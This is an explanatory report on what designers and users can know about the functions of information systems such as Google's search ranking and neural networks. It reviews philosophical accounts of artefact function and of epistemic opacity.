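# What designers and users can know about the functions of complex information systems, and what explanation requires

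## Information systems, their functions and the questions asked about them

An information system is an artefact of people, software and data, built to turn data into outputs that people can use. Examples include search engines, payroll programs, stock-control systems, social networks and chat assistants. People are part of the system because it depends on what they do. A stock-control system works only if a clerk enters the deliveries, and a social network has no posts to display unless people write them.

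The designer of a system is the person or organisation that makes it and decides what it should do. The user is the person or organisation that uses it for their own purposes. One party can hold both roles. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on top of another company's AI system. The company is a user of the underlying system and the designer of the chatbot. A customer who types in a complaint is a user of both systems, probably without knowing that there are two.

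Users often cannot explain why a system acts as it does, just as most drivers cannot explain how a gearbox works. The engineers who designed the gearbox can explain it, but the designers of many present-day information systems can explain only part of their systems' behaviour, or none of it. How much anyone can explain depends on the question, and people easily confuse several different questions, partly because the word "function" has two meanings.

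### Two meanings of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns an output to every input. In everyday speech, a thing's function is what it is for, as when someone asks about the function of a valve. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) write in *On malfunctioning software* that software has a function "in the teleological sense, rather than in the mathematical one", where "teleological" means relating to purpose.

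Their main example, a few lines of code that calculate factorials, shows both meanings. The mapping goes from whole numbers to whole numbers. It takes 0 to 1 and any larger number *n* to *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, so 4 goes to 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The program's purpose is to give a factorial to somebody who wants one, perhaps to count the ways of seating guests along a table.

Suppose the programmer types a plus sign where the multiplication sign should be, an error that Floridi and colleagues also consider. Given 4, the program returns 11. It still computes a mapping (*n* goes to 1 + *n*(*n* + 1)/2), and the computer carries out every step correctly. One can't tell from the list of inputs and outputs that 11 is a mistake without also knowing what the programmer intended the program to compute.

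Designers and users may also differ about what a program is for. Floridi and colleagues trace the whole issue of malfunction to gaps between the function the designer intended and the purpose the user perceives. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing gets its function from its maker's intentions, its present contribution to some larger whole, or the history that explains why it is there. Here, "function" on its own means what a thing is for, and "mapping" means a function in the mathematical sense.

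### Three questions about a search result

Ranking is the part of a search engine that orders the matching pages. Brin and Page (1998) described their prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. Its first result for "cellular phone" was a study of how talking on the phone distracts drivers. We can ask three questions about this result.

- What is the ranking for? Brin and Page gave their primary goal as high-quality search results.
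- How does it work? The prototype combined several measurements of each page. Among them were how close together the words of the query stood, what other pages wrote in their links to it, and PageRank, a score that estimates a page's importance from the links leading to it, much as citations give a rough idea of a paper's importance.
- Why did it give this result? The study of drivers had a high PageRank.

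Brin and Page could answer all three questions, though they were less sure how to set the formula's many adjustable numbers, which fixed how much each measurement counted. They called finding good values "something of a black art". They had a trusted user grade search results, then changed the formula and checked how the change affected all the searches already graded.

A person can know one of these answers without knowing the others. Brin and Page explained that the top result for "bill clinton" appeared without a title because their software had never fetched the page. It had placed the page based on the links pointing to it. Someone who hears this knows why that page came up but still knows little about how the engine orders the other 24 million pages.

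Someone can also know how a ranking works without knowing what it is for. Brin and Page worried that a search engine funded by advertising could add a small bonus to the scores of friendly companies, and that hardly anyone would notice. A newly hired engineer who found such a bonus in the formula could calculate every result by hand and explain exactly why one page ranked above another. But she would have to ask whoever added the bonus whether it was meant to help searchers or to please a business partner. Outsiders know even less. Brin and Page had noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name, and that the airline had bought an expensive advertisement tied to that search. They plainly suspected a motive, but the page could equally have been missing because the search engine was poor.

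Google's ranking has since become far more elaborate. Pandu Nayak, a senior figure in Google Search, described it under oath in October 2023, in the US government's antitrust case against the company. According to Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, the index held perhaps 400 billion documents in 2020. It lists, for every word, the pages containing that word. The engine collects pages that contain all the words in a query until it has tens of thousands. It then uses a set of signals, "maybe over a hundred" by Nayak's count, to cut these to several hundred. A signal is a measurement such as how well a page fits the topic of the query, how reliable the page is, or how often people clicked on it after similar searches. Most of the machine-learning systems adjust the scores only after this cut. One of them, RankBrain, is so expensive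 to run that Google applies it to just the top twenty or thirty pages.

Searchers are told much less than this. Google's *How results are automatically generated* names relevance and usefulness as the aim, lists factors such as the words of the query, the expertise of sources and the searcher's location, and states that the weight of each factor varies with the query. In a separate guide, Google describes its better-known ranking systems in a few sentences each. Someone looking for a hair salon can learn from these pages what Google says the ranking is for and roughly what goes into it, but not why one salon ranked above another.

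The designers do not know for certain what the person searching wants. Nayak testified that they "can only hope to guess" each user's intent. Google instead computes a score from the judgements of about 16,000 human raters, whom it asks to put themselves in the place of a typical user. Nayak thought the score tracked helpfulness well for users as a whole, though a higher score may not mean that any given user is better served.

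### Written rules and trained weights

Much of the difficulty in answering "how does it work?" comes from differences in how software is made. The factorial program consists of written rules. A programmer included each line to perform a step they wanted, and if the output is wrong, they can find the faulty line and correct it.

A good deal of Google's ranking was still of this kind in early 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the same case. Kim described almost every signal as "hand-crafted", meaning that engineers look at data, choose a curve that turns a measurement into a score, and decide on its thresholds. For most signals they fit the curve by regression, a standard statistical method, so even the hand-crafted parts contain numbers that nobody picked. But an engineer chose the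 shape of the curve and knows what each number in it does. Kim said Google works this way so that it knows what to fix when something breaks. Kim's account calls for some caution, because Google's lawyers were on the call and much of it concerned how easily competitors could copy the company's work if they had its data. Kim nevertheless named two exceptions to the hand-crafting, RankBrain and the newer DeepRank, both of which rely on neural networks.

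A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers of simple units, called neurons after the cells that loosely inspired them. Every connection between two units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, puts the total through a fixed, simple curve, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights therefore determine what the network does with an input. Nobody writes them. They usually start out random, and a training program adjusts them. The program feeds in an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the error grows as that weight increases. The program repeats this over a vast number of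 examples.

The training objective is the score that training pushes the network to improve. Designers choose it, but it seldom matches what they want the system to do. Bengio and colleagues give the example of language models, which developers may train to predict the next word of a text when their real goal is a product that gives accurate and helpful information. Google's staff made a similar point about search in a presentation that Search Engine Land quotes from the trial exhibits. They warned that showing people whatever they want to click on is not the ultimate goal of ranking, because it would promote low-quality click-bait. Clicks are still useful training data, and Google trains DeepRank on user data and then adjusts it with the raters' scores.

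The designers of a neural network specify the arrangement of its layers, the training program, the objective and the rules for selecting data, but the weights determine what the finished network does with a particular input. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

This ignorance can persist even when nothing is hidden. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers with access to a network can read every weight, rerun any input with identical results, and change any part to see what happens. This is more access than biologists have to a living cell, but it does not by itself give researchers an understanding of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe what is missing using David Marr's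 (1982) three levels for studying any information-processing machine. The first level is the goal of the computation and why that goal is appropriate, which is close to asking what the machine is for. The second is the step-by-step procedure the machine follows, and the third is the physical means that carry out the procedure. The question "how does it work?" covers both the second and third levels. For a neural network, researchers know practically everything about the arithmetic at the lowest level but usually do not know what procedure it carries out.

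Google's engineers have had difficulty saying what some of their own ranking systems do. In March 2016, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Paul Haahr* (2016) reported that a leading ranking engineer had told a conference that Google did not fully understand RankBrain. Collins, in notes on the same session, reported more specifically that Google had, after much effort, understood how RankBrain works but not exactly what it was doing. Both are second-hand summaries of a spoken remark, but Nayak said much the same on the record when he testified seven years later. He was confident that DeepRank had learned something about language and something about the world, but said he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement" of either. He also thought it risky to hand all of ranking to such systems, because ranking would then be very hard to control. By 2025, according to notes from the US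 Department of Justice, Google had a version called eDeepRank, an attempt to break the network's scores down into components that engineers could understand.

### Black boxes and general-purpose models

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can observe but whose inner workings they cannot follow. Whether a system is a black box therefore depends on the observer. Google keeps its scoring curves secret, so they are a black box to the public. DeepRank is partly a black box even to the people who run it.

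Explainable AI is the research field that develops methods for giving people understandable reasons for an AI system's outputs. Some of these methods work by changing the system's input slightly and observing the output, without examining its internals.

Bengio and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand the inner workings of a model, including why it generated a particular output. Researchers also use the word for the work of gaining this understanding, and many writers do not separate it sharply from explainable AI. In one small success, OpenAI trained a language model with most of its weights forced to zero, and its researchers found the few connections the model uses to close a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Those connections could still perform the task after the rest of the model was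 removed, and the model failed at it when they were removed. Large parts of such models remained unexplained, even though they are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform many kinds of task, such as summarising a report, writing software and answering questions about chemistry, whereas a narrow model does one job, such as ranking web pages or playing chess. The best-known general-purpose models are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on enormous quantities of text. A model is usually one component of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

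All three questions are harder to answer for a general-purpose model. People use the same model for legal drafting, homework and company, so "What is it for?" has no short answer. Bengio and colleagues report that such models have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and spread what they represent across many neurons, which makes it difficult to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output, and developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

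## What it means for a system to have a function

A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do, even when it fails to do it. A worn-out light bulb is still for giving light. Anything that works also has many effects that are not its function. A saw cuts wood, but it also makes noise and scatters sawdust. An account of functions has to distinguish a thing's function from its other effects and allow for the thing failing to perform it. Philosophers have worked mostly on hearts, can openers and steam engines, but their disagreements matter for information systems too, because they affect where someone would have to look to find out what a system is for.

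### Why structure does not settle function

Peter Kroes, a Dutch philosopher of technology, asked whether a description of an artefact's structure could explain its function. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, recounts Kroes's example, the Newcomen steam engine. A boiler turns water into steam, which takes up much more room than the water did. The steam fills a cylinder containing a piston. A jet of cold water condenses the steam and leaves a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure moves the piston. The piston moves a large beam, which drives a water pump.

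It follows that the Newcomen engine can drive a pump, but not that it is for driving pumps, or even for moving the beam. Kroes tried to get from capacity to function with a rule of action: if the engine will drive a pump when someone operates it properly, then anyone who wants to drive a pump should use one. De Ridder replies that the same reasoning works for anything else the engine can do. If it can tear things apart, then anyone who wants to tear things apart should use a Newcomen engine. Similarly, a rock star who wants to smash loudspeakers may rationally use an electric guitar, but smashing loudspeakers is not what guitars are for. An object's capacities support many such rules, and nothing in the object determines which capacity is its function.

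De Ridder concludes that Kroes conflated two tasks. Explaining how a thing does something requires only its parts and their arrangement, but establishing what it is for requires facts from outside it, about its history, designers or users. The engineer who finds an unexplained bonus in a ranking formula can explain how the bonus works but has not established what it is for.

### Intention, causal role, selection and use plans

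On the designer's-intention account, an artefact's function depends on what its designer meant it to do. *Function and forethought in design* (Bamford 2021) quotes a broad version from the philosopher Karen Neander (1991), in which a thing's function is the end for which some agent designed it, made it, put it in place or at least kept it. The thing need not work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, Neander requires only that the designer believe or hope it will have the desired effect. Users can give functions too, so a woman who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel that function at that moment. Bamford defends a narrower version based on the design brief, the statement of what a client wants. In this version, the artefact's function is to meet the requirements listed in the brief under the conditions it specifies.

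In 1975 Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis*, left intentions out. He wanted to know how scientists explain what a complicated whole can do, and one of his examples was an assembly line. The line can make its product because each worker can do one task and because the workers do their tasks in a certain order. A worker can do many other things, but her function on the line is whichever task the explanation mentions. In general terms, let *s* be a system that can do *ψ*, let *x* be one of its parts, and let *A* be an analysis of how *s* does *ψ*. Relative to *A*, the function of *x* in *s* is to do *φ* if and only if

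1. *x* can do *φ* in *s*, and
2. *A* adequately explains how *s* can do *ψ*, partly by citing the fact that *x* can do *φ*.

This is a causal-role function, and it changes with the capacity under study. The heart's function is to pump in an explanation of how blood carries food and oxygen around the body, but it would be to throb in an explanation of how the body makes its characteristic noises. Cummins disliked the second result and tried to limit it by arguing that talk of functions is worthwhile to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind from them, so that the explanation rests mostly on how the parts are organised. He admitted that this is a matter of degree: a machine that solves logic problems by storing ones and zeros qualifies very well, while a body noise made up of smaller noises hardly does.

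His definition also implies that a whole system has no function unless it is itself part of something larger. For example, a search engine would have one function relative to a company's capacity to earn money and another relative to a university's capacity to do research. Cummins knew that people often equate a thing's function with what its designer intended it to do. He thought this didn't help scientists when the designer is unknown or when the actual and intended functions are likely to differ, and he gave complex computers as an example of the latter.

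Two years earlier Larry Wright had offered an account on which a function explains why a thing is there. When someone asks why a gate has spikes on top, "to keep intruders out" seems to answer the question. Wright's formula has two parts. The function of *X* is *Z* if and only if

1. *X* is there because it does *Z*, and
2. *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there.

People put spikes on gates because spikes keep intruders out. The heart's noise is a consequence of the heart's being there, but the heart isn't there because it makes noise. Cummins objected that pumping blood isn't why the heart is there either. If there is some sense of "because" in which the heart is there because it pumps blood, he wrote, that sense needs explaining as much as "function" does.

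Ruth Millikan and Neander explain it by history. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, takes the proper function of a biological trait to be the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In the fuller wording that Buller quotes, a part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and that led natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Neander keeps this for organisms and uses the intention account for artefacts. Millikan wanted one definition for both. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough summary of it. For *F* to be a proper function of *A*, one of two conditions must hold, and either comes close to being enough:

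1. *A* is a copy of earlier things that actually did *F*, partly thanks to the features copied, and *A* exists because they did it.
2. *A* is the product of something that has *F* as its own proper function in the circumstances, and that normally brings *F* about by producing things like *A*.

Functions of the first kind are direct functions, also called selected functions in this report. Functions of the second kind are derived functions, which Millikan uses to account for inventions. She holds that evolution has given human intentions the function of producing whatever would accomplish their purpose. A new kind of can opener therefore gets its function from its inventor's intention, even if it never opens a can.

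Millikan ties functions to history, so she accepts the strange consequence that if an exact double of a person came together by chance, the thing in its chest would have no function. She compares it to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't.

Cummins argued that selection can't explain why an organism has a given part. The contractile vacuole pumps excess water out of single-celled creatures that live in fresh water, but some marine species, which have the reverse problem, have one too. An organism grows what its genes specify, useful or not, and selection only weeds out the unsuccessful. Millikan's historical definition is compatible with much of this, because it concerns why things of a certain kind are still around. She also thinks that Cummins is defining what it is to function *as* something, whereas she is defining what it is to have a purpose. Clouds, for example, function as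 rain-makers in the water cycle but have no purpose.

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, also Dutch philosophers of technology, base their account on the use plan, a series of considered actions, including handling an artefact, by which a user can reach a goal. In their hair dryer example, the user fetches the dryer, plugs it in, switches it on, moves the warm air over their hair, switches it off and puts it away (Vermaas and Houkes 2003, *Developing Plans of Use*). In their view, designers mainly make such plans, and describe a new object when a plan requires one.

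Their ICE theory defines functions by way of these plans. In the version that Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, set out, a person is justified in ascribing to an item the function of doing *φ*, relative to a use plan and a body of evidence, if and only if three conditions hold:

- I: the person believes that the item can do *φ*, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because the item can do *φ*.
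- C: the person can justify both beliefs from the evidence.
- E: the person has passed the plan on to others and vouched for these beliefs, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds them.

The letters in "ICE" stand for intention, causal role and evolution, the last because plans spread from person to person. The evidence needed to ascribe a function can be modest. De Ridder allows a newcomer to rely on the words on the package, where an engineer would have a full technical explanation. Houkes and Vermaas define when somebody is entitled to ascribe a function to a thing, not what gives the thing its function. They had material objects in mind and write of "physicochemical" capacities, so for a search engine the relevant capacities are what the software can do when it runs on its machines.

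Vermaas and Houkes argue that both intentions and physical facts are necessary for an artifact to have a function. In their example, the designer of a laser-guided saw hopes it will prove her skill. A theory based only on intentions would count proving her skill as a function of the saw, and one based only on physical effects would count scattering sawdust. Their ICE theory excludes both as functions because the user's plan for cutting wood does not depend on either.

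### Four hard cases

De Ridder gives three cases that distinguish these accounts: a mad designer sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks, a practical joker removes the microphone from a phone, and a rock star smashes loudspeakers with a guitar. A fourth case is duct tape, which people use to patch hoses and hold on car mirrors, whatever its first makers intended.

| Account | Are the matchsticks for space travel? | Is the phone still for talking? | Is the guitar for smashing loudspeakers? | Is the tape for mending things? |
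|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | Yes | Yes | No | Only once a maker intends it for mending |
| Causal role | No | No | Yes, in an analysis of how the show ends in wreckage | Yes, wherever it holds something together |
| Selection history | No for Wright, yes for Millikan | Yes | No | Once makers keep producing it because it mends things |
| ICE theory | No, for lack of evidence | Yes, until the owner learns of the joke | No, unless the player passes on the plan | Once menders pass on the plan |

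De Ridder thinks it absurd to call the matchsticks a spacecraft, and blames the simple intention account for requiring no evidence that they could work. But one can say that the matchsticks are *for* space travel without saying that they *are* a spacecraft, much as Bamford says that a perpetual motion machine has a function it cannot perform. Millikan has to say something similar, because the matchsticks are the product of an intention. The mad designer meets condition I of the ICE theory, since he believes in his spacecraft, but he fails condition C. A customer with good reason to trust him might meet all three conditions, because testimony counts as evidence.

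The phone is a problem for Cummins's definition because it can't carry voices, and the definition requires a part to be capable of performing its function. Cummins allowed that people sometimes say a thing's function is what its designer intended, even when the thing can't do it, but he set that use aside. Millikan treats such cases as the main reason to define function by history, since the phone still has the function of carrying voices as a copy of phones that did. Under Wright's formula, it has that function only if *X* refers to phones in general, because this phone doesn't carry voices.

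On the ICE theory as it stands, the owner can say that the phone is for talking as long as she doesn't know about the joke. Once she finds out, she no longer believes the phone can carry her voice, so condition I fails and she can't ascribe the function. De Ridder changes the condition so that she must believe the phone has *or should have* the capacity. She may believe the phone would have worked if nobody had interfered with it, or that it ought to work given what its designers said. For things that have worn out, he adds the belief that they used to have the capacity.

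The repaired definition still excludes the matchsticks, even though their designer also said that they would fly, because De Ridder requires designers to be competent. They must be broadly rational and skilled, with good grounds for their beliefs. Another worry is that the definition now contains the "should" it was meant to explain. De Ridder traces the "should" to the trust that people may reasonably place in competent engineers, which law and commerce back with sanctions. If his car won't start, he can complain that it ought to, because engineers built it to provide transport. A parent has much weaker grounds for complaint if the drone of driving has always sent a child to sleep and one day fails to.

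De Ridder's competence assumption requires designers to have correct beliefs about how the artefact works, which is a hard requirement for the designers of a neural network to meet. They may still have good evidence from tests that the network can do a certain job, and condition C requires no more than that.

The guitar example shows how permissive the causal-role account is. Cummins would probably say that "the guitar wrecked the loudspeakers" involves too little organisation for talk of functions to be worthwhile, but his definition doesn't exclude it. Neander's broad version has a similar problem, since the rock star intends to smash the loudspeakers just as the woman with the shoe intends to drive in the nail. On the ICE theory, smashing isn't a function of the guitar if the player swings it on impulse, because he has passed no plan on to anyone. If he taught other players to do it, smashing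 would become a function relative to that plan, but not a proper function. Houkes and Vermaas reserve "proper use" for plans with an established social standing, which typically come from recognised designers.

The accounts differ mostly over when duct tape gains its new function. Cardinale and Runde's *From Dishwashing to Dishwasher Cooking* studies this kind of change, in which users find a new use for a device without altering it much. On the causal-role account, the tape has a mending function the first time it holds a mirror on. On the ICE theory, it has one once someone with good evidence that the tape works for mending tells others about this use. On the selection account, it gains the function later, when mending helps to explain why factories still make the tape, and there may be no exact date for that. On the designer's-intention account, the tape doesn't have the function until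 a maker produces it with repairs in mind, however many repairs have already succeeded.

Houkes and Vermaas describe a similar case in which both uses are well established. People take aspirin in occasional high doses for pain and in low daily doses to prevent blood clots, so the same tablet is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in the other. They add that a mobile phone with ever more features would be many things at once. This applies even more to a general-purpose language model.

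### Where selection fits artefacts badly

Selection accounts of function work best for biological traits such as hearts and wings, because a trait that helps its owner reproduce gets copied as a result. Bamford argues that in human affairs things can succeed without being copied and be copied without succeeding. A supervised injecting centre for drug users in Sydney may save lives, but opposition prevented others from copying it. People in the nineteenth century kept building penitentiaries even though these failed to reform their inmates. The Sydney Opera House has a function, though nobody intends to copy it. Pumping can be the function of hearts only if some hearts pump, but a type of artefact can have a function even if every example fails to perform it.

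Bamford's deeper point is that people copy a tool because they expect it to go on being useful, whereas natural selection has no expectations. If a country is about to switch to the metric system, people will stop copying the carpenter's imperial ruler, however well it has worked. This seems right about why people make things, but it doesn't rule out selected functions for artefacts altogether. When a company keeps a feature because it has worked, the feature's past success partly explains why it is there, even though that success affects the decision through a manager's expectations.

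Bamford also discusses the philosopher Françoise Longy's proposal that testing prototypes is a form of selection. Suppose a laboratory crash-tests several triggers for car airbags and one of them, M12, does best. Longy would say that M12 has acquired a selected function. Bamford replies that the laboratory tested M12 only because it was already meant to trigger airbags. The company may also choose another trigger that is cheaper to fit. And the laboratory selects for success in tests, which may not carry over to the road, whereas natural selection works on what happens in real life. Longy answers that a good test shows what the trigger would do in real life. The dispute also matters for neural networks, since training keeps changes to the weights that improve a score.

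### Designers or communities of users

Beth Preston, a philosopher who studies material culture, keeps Millikan's direct functions and drops the derived ones. She objects that derived functions arbitrarily favour designers, because if a designer's purpose can give a thing a function, a user's purpose should be able to do so too. In her view, both functions and intentions arise from a community's patterns of use and reproduction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her argument, people can intend to put a plate under a potted plant only in a culture that has both plates and potted plants. Preston accepts that a wholly new device has no proper function, though it has a causal-role function if it works.

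Many philosophers find it hard to believe that opening cans wasn't the proper function of the first working can opener. Things that have never worked are also a problem for Preston, and she has revised her definition to include them. An item now has the proper function of producing an effect if that effect helps explain how people have used such items and why they reproduced them, whether or not the effect ever occurs. Bamford tests this on baldness lotions, which neither grew hair nor made anyone taller. Only the failure to grow hair is a failure of function, apparently because people made and bought the lotions in the hope of growing hair. An effect that never occurs can't explain much unless somebody had it in mind.

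Bamford's main example is the fire escape. From 1860 New York required large tenements without a fireproof internal staircase to have fireproof balconies and stairs on the outside. Tenants dried washing, stored furniture and slept on them, often leaving no way past in a fire. The escapes were still for escaping from fire. The city kept requiring them for that purpose, and blocking one was an offence, even if magistrates were reluctant to punish it. Bamford makes a similar argument from the Building Code of Australia, which sets the width of the exits from an open spectator stand at 1.25 metres for 120 people and 3 metres for 280. People can know what these exits are for before any full stand has burned down.

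These examples are strong evidence against the idea that a thing's function is determined by how people actually use it. They are weaker evidence that designers determine functions, because the escapes were put on the walls to serve the city's purpose. On a view between Preston's and Bamford's, designers' intentions usually determine functions, but only because users accept designers' authority to determine them. That authority is a social fact and can have exceptions. Money is an extreme case of a function that depends on social acceptance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle argues that gold and bitcoin serve as money because people collectively accept them as money.

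Bamford answers Preston's charge of favouritism by saying that designers are obliged to serve users' purposes as the brief expresses them, so designers and users both have reason to agree on what a thing is for. This answer works well when the users are the client, or when the client looks after them. But the client for a search engine funded by advertising is the company that owns it, and searchers have no say in the brief.

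### Who could know a system's function

In the earlier example, an engineer finds a small bonus for certain companies in a ranking formula. If the designer's intention determines the bonus's function, whoever added it knows that function better than anyone else. If that person has died and left no record, knowledge of the function may be lost, even though the engineer can read every line of the formula.

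On the causal-role account, she needs no testimony because she can study the formula and find that the bonus contributes to the engine's capacity to favour certain companies. If those companies happen to have good pages, the bonus may also contribute to the engine's capacity to satisfy searchers. There is no further fact about which is the real function. Designers have no special authority, but anyone who claims to know the function needs an analysis of the system. A part of a neural network could therefore have a causal-role function that nobody knows.

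If selection history determines function, she needs to find out why the bonus survived. The programmer may have added it to help searchers, while managers may have kept it through ten revisions because the companies were paying. In that case, the programmer would be wrong about the function of his own code. History is often hard to recover, but Millikan thinks that a thing's present features are very good evidence of its proper function, just as the colour of litmus paper is very good evidence of acidity. William Harvey, for example, discovered what the heart is for without knowing anything about natural selection.

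The ICE theory requires less than knowledge for ascribing a function to a system. Most users must take a competent designer's word for what a system does, and they can be justified in ascribing a function on that basis and still be wrong. The theory is awkward to apply to a secret bonus. Searchers have no grounds for ascribing a function to the bonus, however much it changes their results, because no one has given them a plan that relies on it. The company's wish to please its partners would not give the bonus a function either, since Vermaas and Houkes exclude commercial goals that are not the goals of any user's plan. But if the search company told a partner about the bonus, and the partner used it to attract customers, the partner would be a user with its own plan and could justifiably ascribe a function to the bonus.

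## What opacity is and whether it can be removed

The engineer who finds an unexplained bonus in a ranking formula can at least read the formula. Most people who depend on information systems know much less than she does, and philosophers call this lack of knowledge opacity. Their discussions usually start from two definitions by Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was writing about scientists who rely on simulations:

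- A process is *opaque* to a knower X at time *t* if and only if, at *t*, it has some epistemically relevant element that X does not know.
- A process is *essentially opaque* to X if and only if X, being the kind of thing X is, could never know all of those elements.

The epistemically relevant elements are, roughly, the ones a person must know to judge whether the output is justified. Humphreys says they depend on the kind of process, and they can also depend on the person. One mathematician may count a step of a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to write down.

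Opacity therefore depends on the knower, just as whether a system is a black box depends on the observer. It also depends on time, because a process can become opaque to an organisation that once understood it. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still use while the last generation trained in it retires. A company's payroll program can become opaque to the company even if the code stays the same.

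Essential opacity is relative to a knower, X, but not to a time. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif takes the condition about X's nature to concern only how much real people can take in under real constraints. Humphreys allows for a machine that could know what no human can.

The word "all" makes the first definition very strict, since one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it hard to know and understand why its results arise. Adding "understand" matters because someone might know every element of a process and still not understand it.

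### Three ways of dividing opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, divides opacity into three kinds by cause. Companies and states keep some algorithms secret, many people lack the technical skill to read the public ones, and some machine-learning systems are too large and complex for even skilled readers with full access to understand. All three causes affect Google's ranking. The public can't see the scoring curves, many searchers couldn't interpret them if they did, and Google's own engineers can't say precisely what the DeepRank network has learned. Of the three divisions of opacity discussed here, only Burrell's includes secrecy and lack of technical skill, which prevent most users from understanding these systems.

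Creel (2019), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets those two causes aside and asks what an expert with full access may still not know. She distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, of the code that carries it out, and of a particular run on particular hardware and data. Her examples show how each can be missing:

- Algorithm: climate models grow as scientists add sub-models of clouds, oceans and ice, and programmers hold them together with fixes that work for no principled reason. After enough fixes, nobody may be able to state the procedure that the whole model follows.
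- Code: cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that their field had not known about, although they had known the algorithm all along.
- Run: cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a telescope carried by a balloon. The algorithm and the code are both correct, and the result is wrong.

Burrell's division has no obvious place for the flipped bits, which have nothing to do with secrecy, skill or scale.

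The computer scientist Anders Søgaard classifies the opacity of neural networks by what a person wants to explain. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, its inputs lead to its outputs. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its weights came from its training data. A network with only two weights can be easy to follow and still be training-opaque, because thousands of examples may have shifted each weight, in a random order that nobody recorded. An enormous decision tree (a nested set of if-then questions) is inference-opaque because nobody can grasp the whole, but it isn't training-opaque, because anyone can recompute each branch from statistics of the data.

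Søgaard concludes that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque. This seems right for the model as a whole but less so for single outputs. A balanced decision tree with a million end points applies only about twenty tests to any one input, and a patient person could follow them.

Training-opacity also matters for knowing the functions of a network's parts. Selection accounts hold that a part's function depends on why it survived. If so, someone could follow every calculation in the network and still not know the history that determines what its parts are for.

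### Opacity before computers

Humphreys thought computers had created a new kind of opacity. Before the 1940s, he wrote, theoretical science could not automate the steps from theory to application in a way that put some of them completely out of human reach. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argues that governments have been managing this kind of opacity since the eighteenth century. Rulers who can't be everywhere appoint officials, then appoint auditors because they can't follow what the officials do.

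Schliesser's companion essay, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, traces the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that the number of people who help to supply an ordinary day-labourer's comforts "exceeds all computation". Nobody could list all the steps involved, but divided labour isn't always opaque to everyone. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony organised many human computers to produce mathematical tables. Each needed to understand only their own step, while the mathematician in charge could survey the whole process and check any part of it. Charles Babbage modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement, and Schliesser suggests that it helps explain why early writers on computing worried so little about opacity.

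Humphreys had seen parallels with research that no single member of a team fully understands, but he thought the sources of opacity in computing were "very different". Schliesser is right that Humphreys's definition covers Smith's case, so opacity is older than computers. But in a workshop or a ministry, somebody usually understands each step, and an investigator can ask them. D. S. Battistoli, a reader of Schliesser's essay, objected similarly that a sovereign can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy did something, but no known auditor could do the same for a language model. Schliesser was sympathetic but didn't want to rule out future methods. He claims that language models intensify an old problem. They replace steps that someone could have followed, and they make it harder to trace a failure back to its cause, as investigators do after an air crash.

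### The argument for opacity in principle

Humphreys's case for essential opacity can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. To know why a computation's output is justified, a person must know all of the computation's epistemically relevant elements.
2. The individual steps are among those elements.
3. Some computations have so many steps that no person or group could examine them all.
4. What stops people is human nature (short lives, slow arithmetic, small memories) and not a lack of training or access.

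It follows that these computations are essentially opaque to human beings.

One reply is that people could slow the computation down and check it step by step. Humphreys wrote in 2004, in a passage that Creel quotes, that a computation slow enough for a human to examine each step would in principle become transparent. But a language model with a billion weights, which is small by present standards, performs roughly a billion multiplications to produce one word or piece of a word. A person who checked one multiplication a second would need about 32 years without breaks, or 95 years at eight hours a day. Creel answers that the difficulty is the computation's size, because checking it can take longer than a lifetime. She doesn't think speed is the difficulty, because a computer finishes even the simplest calculation too fast for anyone to watch, and people can still inspect it afterwards.

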